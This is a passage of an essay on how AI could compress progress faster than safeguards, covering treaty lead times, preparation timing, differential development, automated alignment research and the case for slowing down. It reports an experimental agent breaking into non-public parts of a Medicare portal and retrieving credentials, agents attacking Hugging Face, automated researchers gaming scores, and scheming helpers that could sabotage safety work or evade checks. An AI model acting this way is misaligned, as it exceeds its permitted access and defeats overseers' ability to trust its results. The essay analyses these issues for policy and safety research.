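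Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the Collingridge dilemma as more or less the same as the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. The two overlap, but a legislature that could pass laws overnight would solve the pacing problem and still not know which laws to pass. Compression makes the pacing problem worse by definition, but it worsens the lack of knowledge only where experience accumulates more slowly than the technology spreads.

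The dilemma also applies to the compression of progress itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if people wait until they are certain an intelligence explosion is coming, it will be too late to prepare. The explosion would show up especially late in national statistics.

### How long safeguards have taken

A safeguard's lead time is the calendar time from the start of work on it until it is in force. Past lead times have varied greatly, and the longest were for measures that needed rival governments to agree.

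| Safeguard | Work began | In force | Lead time | Old-pace progress in that time at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | June 1946 | March 1970 | 24 years | 240 years |
| US guidelines on recombinant DNA | June 1973 | June 1976 | 3 years | 30 years |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6.6 to 7.3 years | 66 to 73 years |

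Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The United States presented a plan for international control of atomic energy in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970, more than 31 years after the discovery. By then five countries had tested nuclear weapons.

Governments spent most of those years disagreeing about who should give up what, so faster drafting would have changed little. The final negotiations took about three years, from the first American draft in 1965 to the signing, and ratification took almost two more.

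Recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, is the encouraging case. Paul Berg and his colleagues described the first such molecules in a paper in October 1972. Scientists at a conference in June 1973 asked for a study of the risks, and in 1974 Berg and others called for a voluntary halt to the most worrying experiments. In February 1975, 28 months after Berg's paper, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded in June 1976.

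Things went quickly because there were few researchers, they knew one another, and most American work in the field depended on a single funder. The scientists also raised the alarm before anyone had been hurt and while little money was at stake. AI had none of these advantages by 2026, when several of the world's richest companies were competing to build it.

The EU's AI Act shows how a law can fall behind the technology it regulates while legislators are still writing it. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them. The act came into force in August 2024, and most duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review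 reported in July 2026. If METR's long-run trend holds until December 2027, the length of the software tasks AI can complete will have doubled about twelve times since the proposal.

But fear can shorten these lead times a great deal. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in less than two weeks to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty was in force by October. The three countries had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, though, so the crisis shortened only the last part of a process that had already lasted several years. An estimate of *p* based on past treaties will therefore be too high for emergencies, but one based only on the last two weeks in Moscow will be far too low.

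### Ninety-seven days in 2026

Laws are slow partly because many people have to agree on them. A simpler test is how long it takes the people who must respond to an incident to learn of it. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. The model, an agent without the full safeguards of the company's public products, found a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

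The dates are unusually well documented because the Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence in Australian time:

| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the access until OpenAI had recorded it | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
| From OpenAI's record to its email to the agency | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
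| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | September 10 to 19 | 9 |
| From then until the public announcement | September 19 to 24 | 5 |

Notification therefore took 83 days, and the public learned of the incident after 97 days. (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from June 18, the American date.) At METR's doubling time of 89 days since 2024, the length of tasks AI could complete nearly doubled between the incident and the email. If progress were ten times as fast, 97 days would bring more than two and a half years of progress at the current pace.

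The longest delay was in noticing the intrusion. OpenAI found it only because it reviewed earlier training and evaluation runs after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, hadn't noticed it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would look into why government systems had missed it (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

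ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent another 29 days on what it called "validating and investigating the facts". Even that wasn't long enough to get everything right. OpenAI told the agency by email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But its public statement at the end of September, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A hurried investigation can leave the people who must respond with the wrong facts.

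The email then sat for almost 36 hours in a public inbox that staff checked once a day. A weekend passed before the agency's security team began to verify the report, and they confirmed the weakness the following Tuesday.

AI could shorten much of this. Machines are well suited to searching records for suspicious activity and to some of the checking. If they had done all of OpenAI's part instantly, 14 of the 97 days would have remained, making the response about seven times as fast, still short of the tenfold speed-up in the example. But bad procedure caused most of those 14 days, and a call to the right office might have saved a week. One incident also can't establish a typical response time, especially one that involved aggregate statistics and put nobody in immediate danger.

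The 97 days also cover only the time the news took to spread. The government set up a task force and expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, so a new legal safeguard will take much longer.

### Fewer small failures to learn from

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to search for earlier incidents, and the Medicare incident strengthened the case for an Australian law. Societies have often learned to control a technology this way, from failures serious enough to prompt action but not irreparable. In 80,000 Hours' summary of his interview, Toby Ord points out that people first had weaker versions of cars and guns and learned from manageable harms. If AI suddenly made five years of progress in one year, it might skip the intermediate failures that would otherwise lead to regulation.

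Such a failure can get stalled safety rules passed, as happened with American drug law. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people because its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent without testing it. A bill to strengthen drug regulation had been stuck in Congress since 1933. It became law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths, and required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

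A rough calculation shows how many warnings we could lose if progress sped up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI passes through a stage in which it can cause limited accidents but not catastrophes, that this stage would last ten years at the old pace, and that accidents occur at random about once a year.

| Pace | Length of the stage | Expected accidents | Chance of no accident at all |
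|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 10 years | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 5 times | 2 years | 2 | 14% |
| 10 times | 1 year | 1 | 37% |

The calculation assumes that the number of accidents depends on how much time passes, but it may depend more on how much people use the technology. If ten times as many AI systems were at work during the shorter stage, there would be as many accidents as before to serve as warnings. The series of incidents in 2026, which also involved models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, suggests that widespread use can produce many warnings even when progress is fast.

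But people also need time to act on a warning. If progress were ten times as fast, almost seven years' worth would happen in the eight months that Congress took to act in 1937 and 1938. A law written in response to one technology's failures might take effect after something more dangerous had replaced that technology. And if a company's AI made the jump before the company released anything, only the company's staff could learn from the intermediate versions, and outsiders would depend on the company to report what went wrong.

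Ord's argument is therefore strongest for a sudden jump inside one company, and weaker for fast progress that the public can watch. Ord also assumes that small failures prompt regulation, but they often don't, and a long series of minor accidents can make people complacent. Still, losing these warnings would remove one of the few things that have reliably persuaded legislatures to act quickly.

### Would AI speed up safety work just as much?

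The most natural reply is that AI will speed up work on safeguards too. If it accelerated safety work as much as everything else, *p* would be zero and the inequality would reduce to *L* ≤ *W*. Any safeguard that would have been ready in time at the old pace would still be ready in time, however fast progress became. This requires work on safety and on new capabilities to speed up by the same factor, but it doesn't require equal spending on them.

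For some safety work, the reply is probably right. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready, and machines could help draft and test such standards. Machines can also search software for weaknesses and write repairs, so a defender with a good AI system might fix a flaw before an attacker finds it. The repair still has to reach every computer that runs the software, which can take much longer than writing it.

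Ord expects AI to speed up some kinds of work more than others. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his view, it may speed up programming and capabilities research more than alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or governance work. People would then reach any given level of AI capability less prepared, and with weaker means of control, than they would have at the old pace.

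There is good reason to expect AI to speed up safety research less than capabilities research. AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, and no quick test shows how a system will behave in a situation its designers never imagined. Models have failed to design useful AI tests for METR, which is a small piece of evidence for this difference. The difference could shrink if models acquire better judgment, and automated alignment research is an attempt to make that happen. But even a temporary difference could matter during a fast transition.

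AI advisers could also help people make better use of the time they have left. Heads of government already decide in minutes on questions their staff have studied for weeks. A leader with only 100 waking minutes a day but excellent advisers might decide as well as one with a full day and poor advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such advisers might help significantly, though human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how fast people could make good decisions.

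A leader also has to know whether to trust an AI model's advice. People usually judge an adviser by how earlier advice turned out, but the results of advice about a war, a treaty or a new medicine can take years to see. If a company replaces its model every few months, no model is in use long enough to build much of a record. Two rival governments would also have the problem of trusting each other's models.

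Governments could reduce the slow share almost to zero by letting AI systems negotiate the treaties, run the tests and approve the results. But this would give up a protection, because many of these safeguards exist to let people check, before they rely on an AI system, whether it has made a mistake or is working against them.

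## Which preparations must come early, and which can wait?

Some safeguards take so long that people have to start on them before they can see clearly what the danger will be. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) weighs the advantages of starting early against those of knowing more, for risks that threaten to end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Ord thought that some kinds of work could lose nine-tenths of their value if done too soon.

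### Ord's case for waiting, and the exceptions

Ord imagines somebody who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that another risk was more urgent, that she chose the wrong part of the AI problem, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. She couldn't have known this at the start, but she would have known more if she had waited. Ord calls this nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would stop it. Other things being equal, an hour of work is therefore worth more if it is done later.

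Other things aren't equal, and Ord gives four reasons for working early. Changing direction sooner saves more of the effort that would have gone the wrong way. People who learn skills early can use them for longer, which is why students usually get their degrees at the start of a career. Money and supporters gathered early have more time to multiply. Savings that earn a few percent a year double in two or three decades, and an hour spent recruiting people to a cause might bring in a hundred hours of work later. But recruitment levels off once a movement has reached the people who are easy to persuade, and growing too quickly can change its values or make it collapse. Finally, some work has to be done in sequence, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are.

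Ord concluded that people should first set a direction, build skills and influence, and expand the field, leaving most research on specific dangers for later. He thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much as the same work done later. Both figures are guesses. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or makes a field respectable enough to attract other researchers.

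His advice was for a decade that has now ended, and it assumed, based on a survey of experts, that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. By his own reasoning, the balance should have shifted toward specific work by 2026, even if we accept his current median date of 2038.

Compression also shifts the balance toward starting early. Suppose people can see a danger clearly only once it is five years away at the old pace of progress. At that pace, they then have five years to prepare. At ten times the pace they have six months, so they have to start any safeguard that needs two years of sequential steps before they can see the danger clearly. Ord was least sure how much sequence mattered, because the business examples he knew suggested delays of a couple of years at most. Under compression, even a delay that short could make a safeguard arrive too late.

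But compression would also bring an enormous supply of machine labor just before the danger arrived, which strengthens the case for leaving work to machines if they can do it. Cotton-Barratt (2023), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason not to leave too much. If AI comes late, people will have other chances to prepare, but if it comes soon, only the work done now will help. He therefore argues that society may be doing too little to prepare for AI coming soon, even if that is unlikely.

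### When a problem can wait for better AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of the argument for preparing only for alignment. The argument is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will take over, so no other preparation will matter, and one with the right goals can solve the remaining problems. They agree that some work can wait for better AI. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, searching for drugs by hand today helps only until the new methods arrive.

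They think a problem still needs attention now if it meets any of three conditions:

- Early arrival: the problem comes before there is AI that can deal with it. For example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and would then control any better AI that came later.
- A closing window: the problem comes late, but the chance to solve it disappears sooner. This can happen because early rules set a precedent, because the solution takes years, or because people will agree to it only while they don't know who will end up with power.
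- Better help: work now would make useful AI available sooner or to more people, or would improve the advice it gives.

These conditions sort four common cases as follows:

| Case | Condition it meets | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement between rivals to share power | Closing window | Before anyone knows who will win |
| A slow institution, such as a treaty body | Closing window | Now, with room to change the rules |
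| A technical problem that AI could solve | Usually none | Later, apart from collecting data |
| Rules for space resources | Closing window | Basic limits now, details later |

The case for sharing power early depends on uncertainty about who will win. Suppose one country has an 80 percent chance of building superintelligence first, and its rival has a 20 percent chance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect both to prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble. For the leader, 80 percent of a much richer world is nearly as good as all of it, and much better than risking ending up with nothing. The rival has even more reason to want a guarantee. Once the race is over, the winner no longer faces that risk, so it has less reason to accept 80 percent instead of everything.

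But for the same reason, the winner would be tempted to break the agreement. Signing early doesn't solve this unless somebody can enforce the terms against a country with superintelligence, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very hard to make such promises credible. Limits on power within a country seem more likely to hold, because courts and legislatures already exist to enforce them, though a leader with enough AI might be able to ignore those too.

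Slow institutions meet the condition because of their lead time, which was 24 years for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nearsightedness Ord describes is a difficulty here, because a treaty written too early may regulate the wrong thing. Governments can reduce this problem by creating the institution first and keeping the details adjustable. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, they agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs. In 1990 they tightened the limits to a full phase-out, which the protocol let them do without ratifying a new treaty.

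Technical problems are the best ones to postpone, but even these may need some early work. Better data can let developers train a useful system sooner, as happened with AlphaFold, which learned from protein structures that experimenters had collected over decades. And people can't simply leave a problem to advanced AI if they need the solution before they can safely rely on that AI, as with alignment.

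Rules for space may need to come early, though they seem the least urgent of the four. Countries have often turned a temporary technological lead into a lasting one by seizing land, and the first to settle other star systems might keep them indefinitely. Few governments have a stake in distant stars yet, so they could agree fairly easily to require broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System. They could then wait for better advice before deciding who gets which resources. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new space agreements by around 2027, which could set precedents for decades.

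All of this assumes that people will follow good advice once AI can give it. In the interview *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"* (2025), MacAskill says he worries more that people won't care what is right than that they won't know. He gives the example of factory farming, where information about animal suffering is easy to find but most people don't act on it. If he's right, better AI won't settle disputes in which the people with power benefit from the wrong answer, so early rules that affect who has power matter more.

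### The preparations on the list

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a long list of things to do now. They don't match every item to a condition, so the last column below infers some matches from their reasoning. (They also suggest slowing the intelligence explosion, which is a separate question.)

| Preparation | Example | Condition it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Build AI tools that improve reasoning | Fact-checkers, forecasters and policy advisers | Better help |
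| Decide how AI should behave in a crisis | What it does if a president's order may violate the constitution | Early arrival, better help |
| Let public servants use advanced AI | Secure systems, simpler purchasing rules and staff training | Better help |
| Spread understanding of the intelligence explosion | An agreed sign that it has begun | Closing window, because people learn slowly |
| Put responsible people in charge | AI researchers jointly refuse to work for reckless companies | Closing window, because leaders stay for years |
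| Keep power spread out | Data centers and chip suppliers in several democracies | Early arrival, closing window |
| Prepare for digital minds | Research on which rights they should have | Closing window, because of precedent |
| Set limits in space | Consent for missions beyond the Solar System | Closing window, because of precedent |
| Train experts in each problem | A few specialists even in nanotechnology, which may come late | Closing window, because training takes years |

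MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing to declare that the intelligence explosion has begun once AI has automated half the labor of machine-learning researchers. In 2026, Claude wrote more than half of the code at Anthropic but led far less than half of the research. Unless the agreement specified how to measure labor, people would argue about whether the threshold had been reached just when they needed to act.

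The researchers' joint refusal has the clearest deadline. Companies need these people now, but will need them less as AI takes over their work. A refusal in 2026 would hurt a company far more than one made after AI can do most of the research. Putting "responsible" people in charge is harder to plan, because rival politicians and executives will each claim to be the responsible ones.

For digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious, a wrong precedent could be hard to undo. In the same interview, MacAskill suggests a law that expires after 20 years, so that legislators have to start again. This would limit the harm from a mistaken early law on a question he says he can't answer. If compression made progress ten times faster, though, 20 years would be far too long, because it would cover 200 years' worth of progress at the old pace. The law should probably expire after a given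 amount of change instead of a fixed time.

### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom proposed preparing early by influencing which technologies come first, which he called differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that governments should speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones so that, for instance, vaccines and sensors arrive before new biological weapons. He doubted that anyone could permanently block a technology with large commercial value, but thought that changing the order might be enough.

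Bostrom returns to the idea in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, where he conjectures that unless research and development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. If so, delaying a dangerous technology doesn't prevent it, but the delay can still help if protection against it comes first.

The order in which technologies arrive could change the total risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developing superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and developing nanotechnology carries a 5 percent risk. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5 percent. If superintelligence comes first and makes nanotechnology safe, the total is 10 percent. Bostrom used this reasoning in 2002 to argue for developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology,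 because superintelligence would help with the dangers of nanotechnology much more than nanotechnology would help with the dangers of superintelligence.

He added that superintelligence would shorten the vulnerable period between the first dangerous self-copying nanomachines and adequate defenses. Here, compression makes people safer. If the defenses take two years of research after the weapon appears, a tenfold speed-up cuts the exposure to about ten weeks. But if the two years are needed to install the defenses rather than to research them, the exposure still lasts two years.

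The main difficulty is that the same advance often helps with both protection and harm. A program that finds weaknesses in software helps owners repair them and attackers exploit them. Bostrom's example is brain emulation, or scanning a human brain and running it on a computer. Some people hope this would be a safer route to machine intelligence, but the research might teach engineers enough about brains to build a brain-like AI before emulation works. Bostrom thought such an AI might be more dangerous than one built on other principles.

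Something similar has already happened in AI. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's behavior, partly to teach machines goals that nobody can write down exactly. The method made chatbots better behaved, but it also made them useful enough to sell, which helped start the commercial race.

Even an advance in protective technology improves the order of arrival only if it brings the protection forward by more time than it brings the danger forward. Judging this requires forecasting both, which is difficult for the reasons Ord gave. The principle is easiest to apply to technologies with few harmful uses, such as better protective masks, and hardest to apply to general improvements in AI.

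### Leaving safety research to AI

AI that does safety research is the most ambitious protective technology available. If it works, safety research could keep pace with compressed technological progress. The best evidence so far that it could work is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project in Anthropic's Fellows Program.

The researchers chose ten common failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests disguised to get around the rules. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small AI model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents could read one another's findings, but couldn't see the test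 questions or copy the behavior of a stronger model.

Three to five tests measured each failure. The score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75 percent of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares from all n tests together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two tests but nothing on a third scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by concentrating on the easy tests.

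The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The leading method for each failure also improved the result on an extra test that the agents had not been told about, and the methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced safety researchers, 28 in total, had up to eight hours to propose a method and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method outperformed the researchers' ideas on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. In the deception case, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent.

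The comparison with people is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents' winning entry was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison does show how cheap repeated attempts have become. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher, so five agents working for 6.4 hours each cost about $130 plus the price of the chips. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their performance.

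The claim that the methods preserve the models' other abilities is weaker than it sounds. After training with the best methods, scores on a test of following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, because the check reliably catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. But if the methods had no effect and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, ten falls out of ten would happen about once in a thousand tries. (Several cases share a starting model, so these odds are rough.)

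A second experiment is closer to what would happen during an intelligence explosion. Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it raised the alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same kind of score that was used to judge its success. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate.

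### Who checks the helper?

The usual objection to this plan is that people need to trust the helper before they use it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a chain in which each generation of AI provides the evidence that the next one is safe. The first system must not be scheming, that is, secretly pursuing a goal of its own. A scheming system could sabotage the research, and Ord warns in 80,000 Hours' summary of his interview that it could pass its goals on to its successors. Even small risks add up along the chain. If each handover had a 95 percent chance of going well, there would be only about a 60 percent chance of ten in a row going well.

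Bowkis and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if the helper is honest. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a catastrophe just to see whether it would, so they have to rely on indirect signs, such as tests of honesty, and judge what these imply. People are bad at such judgments, and an AI trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they don't notice.

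Adding up the evidence is another problem. Suppose ten tests each have a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 1 percent chance that they all share a blind spot that hides the danger, the chance is at least 1 percent, a hundred million times higher. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share blind spots. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here people might discover the mistake only after releasing the system.

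Chen and colleagues tried to avoid the first of these problems by choosing failures that tests can measure, and they agree that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most of it by agents that resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score, and none of the methods they reported came from cheating. But the system that approved the agents' code and the one that confirmed the cheating both ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so the experiment still illustrates the concern about shared blind spots.

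Checking is also hard for people. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the organization Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred sets of proposed changes full of jargon. Researchers who read through them often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated openly, though nobody could predict when, and they often raised a score while missing the point of the task.

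The objection is therefore strong for research that depends on judgment, but much weaker where a good test exists. People can use a repair from a helper they don't fully trust if they can check it without that helper. An earlier study by Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and trying ideas to designing good tests. Models did badly when METR had them design tests, so people will probably have to do much of that work for now. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests having automated researchers improve the methods for checking AI work before anyone relies on those researchers for more. So running thousands of safety experiments can wait for better AI, but people need to build the tests and find out whether the first helpers are honest before then.

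### A portfolio for short and long timelines

Some of the most valuable preparations take years, and transformative AI may arrive before they are finished. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that this is a weaker reason to avoid them than people think. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A book needs about five years to have much effect, so on his estimate it keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have if transformative AI weren't coming.

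If a project would be worth *V* but has a chance *q* of coming too late, its expected value is (1 − *q*)*V*. In 80,000 Hours' summary, Ord says that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 percent of its value this way. A project that would otherwise achieve ten times as much as a quick one is still worth five times as much after losing half its value. Treaties, new research fields and careers in government can have payoffs of that size.

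The formula treats a late project as worthless and an on-time project as fully valuable. But a treaty organization might still be useful if AI arrived a year before it was finished, and a research project could lose most of its value long before AI transformed the world if machines could do the same work faster. Ord also notes that few people work on AI safety today, which makes quick projects more valuable now than they will be later. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time once these considerations are taken into account.

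Ord's solution is for society to prepare for the whole range of possible dates while individuals specialize. He cites the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose estimates imply a 28 percent chance that AI as good as top experts at nearly all mental work arrives during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next and 13 percent during the one after. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability. Under Ord's approach, someone who can improve safety tests this year should do that, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should take it. Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for AI arriving soon, while people who already work on AI safety may do too little to prepare for it arriving late.

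### Resilience without a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades, would rather not base policy on arrival dates. In "AI as Normal Technology", they recommend building resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harms nobody can predict. They reject measures that help only if one forecast is right and do damage otherwise. Their main example is restricting powerful AI to a few companies. This might help if superintelligence is close, but if AI is an ordinary technology, it concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed to a failure at one of those companies. They don't think a compromise between the two forecasts would work either, because a measure that reduces risk in one case can increase it in the other.

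Resilience depends on having time to recover, which compression would reduce. Suppose a serious shock comes every ten years and society needs two years to recover, so it spends a fifth of its time recovering. If shocks come ten times as often and recovery still takes two years, each new shock arrives before society has recovered from the last. Resilience is a good strategy for unknown dangers that are limited in size, but people who take superintelligence seriously need more than resilience, because it can't help with a catastrophe that nobody survives.

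Even so, Ord's portfolio and Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience have a lot in common. Both would support these measures:

- Companies have to report serious AI incidents promptly, as OpenAI failed to do after the Medicare intrusion, and whistleblowers have legal protection.
- Governments hire technical experts and train other staff to use AI.
- Software companies and hospitals get help to use AI for defense, and public health agencies improve their ability to detect new diseases.
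- Independent researchers get funding to test AI systems, and legal protection when they publish what they find.

These measures would start to help within a few years and would remain useful if superintelligence took decades to arrive. Most would be worth having even if it never came, because ordinary hackers and epidemics are dangerous enough to justify them.

The two approaches differ more over rights for digital minds, rules for other star systems and agreements to share the benefits of superintelligence, all of which matter much less if AI remains an ordinary technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of this preparation does little harm if nobody ends up needing it. That is a good argument for research and temporary rules, but not for measures with large downsides if the forecast is wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse also share the worry about concentrating AI in a few hands.

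## Should the pace itself be changed?

Another way to prepare for a danger is to change when it arrives. Whether delay helps depends on how the risk builds up. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides existential risks, which threaten to end humanity or permanently ruin its future, into state risks and step risks.

A state risk comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, so it grows with time. An asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth in the next thousand years than in the next ten, and the same is true of nuclear war between rival governments. A step risk comes with a single transition and ends when the transition is over. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the chance of stepping on a mine. He treats the arrival of superintelligence mainly as a step risk.

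He then imagines a lever that speeds up or slows down the world's large-scale development, including its technology and political systems, while everyday life continues at its usual speed. (MacAskill and Moorhouse's world in which people are awake for 100 minutes a day is much like this one with the lever pushed forward.) Pushing the lever forward reduces state risks because humanity spends fewer years exposed to them, but it also gives people less time to prepare for the step.

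Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence is 20 years away and its arrival carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Until then, other dangers carry a fixed risk each year. The total risk is

1 − (1 − yearly risk)^years × (1 − step risk)

The table shows what happens if the lever halves the wait. In the first case the step risk is unchanged, and in the second it rises to 15 percent because there is less time to prepare.

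| Yearly risk from other dangers | 20 years, 10% step risk | 10 years, 10% step risk | 10 years, 15% step risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 15.8% |
| 1% | 26.4% | 18.6% | 23.1% |

Moving faster is worthwhile when other dangers are large, even though it makes the step itself much more dangerous, but when they are small it reduces the risk by less than one percentage point, and even a slight loss of preparation outweighs that.

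In 2014 Bostrom thought the world was closer to the top row. He judged that a catastrophe within a decade was very unlikely if technology stayed as it was, so a ten-year delay would add little risk and could allow time for valuable preparation. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of the chapter, records reader Kenzi Amodei's objection, which is based on the "Great Filter". Nobody has seen signs of other civilizations, so something may usually stop them from spreading through space. An AI that destroyed its makers could still spread visibly, which suggests some other danger may be larger than it looks. This is weak evidence, because we would also see no signs of civilizations if life hardly ever began.

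It makes sense to keep waiting as long as another year lowers the step risk by more than the other dangers add. In the top row, where the step risk is 10 percent, the year has to lower it by only about 0.09 percentage points. Binder (2021) used a model of this kind in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent. Binder also noticed that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even larger risks, because they lose more by waiting.

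### When faster growth is safer

Economists have made a more general case for speed. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that most studies of the trade-off between growth and risk treat stagnation as risk-free. If a dangerous technology already exists, stagnation means living with it indefinitely. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, for example, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not after about 700 years. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

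Their main assumption is that the yearly risk depends on which technologies exist and how much people spend on safety. Faster progress can then raise near-term risk but lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, for two reasons. The first is that humanity spends less time at each level of technology. If a dangerous stage lasts 50 years at a risk of 0.5 percent a year, the total risk is 22 percent. At twice the pace, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk falls to 12 percent.

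The second reason is that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Risk may therefore rise at first, as dangerous technologies appear, and fall once people are rich enough to control them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. Faster growth makes the rich, safe period arrive sooner.

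This result can fail if progress is itself dangerous. Suppose the yearly risk at a given level of technology is proportional to *v*^*k*, where *v* is the pace of progress and *k* measures how strongly the risk depends on that pace. The time spent at that level is proportional to 1/*v*, so the total risk at that level is proportional to *v*^(*k*−1), as long as the risks are small.

| If the pace doubles, the yearly risk | *k* | Total risk | Example |
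|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0 | Halves | War with weapons that already exist |
| Doubles | 1 | Stays the same | Each invention brings its own fixed risk |
| Quadruples | 2 | Doubles | Safeguards fall further behind |

The first row is a pure state risk and the second is a pure step risk. The last row describes the race between dangers and safeguards, where fast progress is more dangerous if institutions are slow.

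In an early version of the paper, Aschenbrenner described another way the result could fail. If risk grows quickly with the size of the economy, and safety research has rapidly diminishing returns, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable at any growth rate. *Existential Risk and Growth* also assumes that a rich society will choose to spend money on safety. In a 2019 forum discussion of the research, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that governments spend on dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that wealth doesn't remove this fear. The Cold War supports the objection, since the United States and the Soviet Union both built thousands of nuclear weapons while getting richer.

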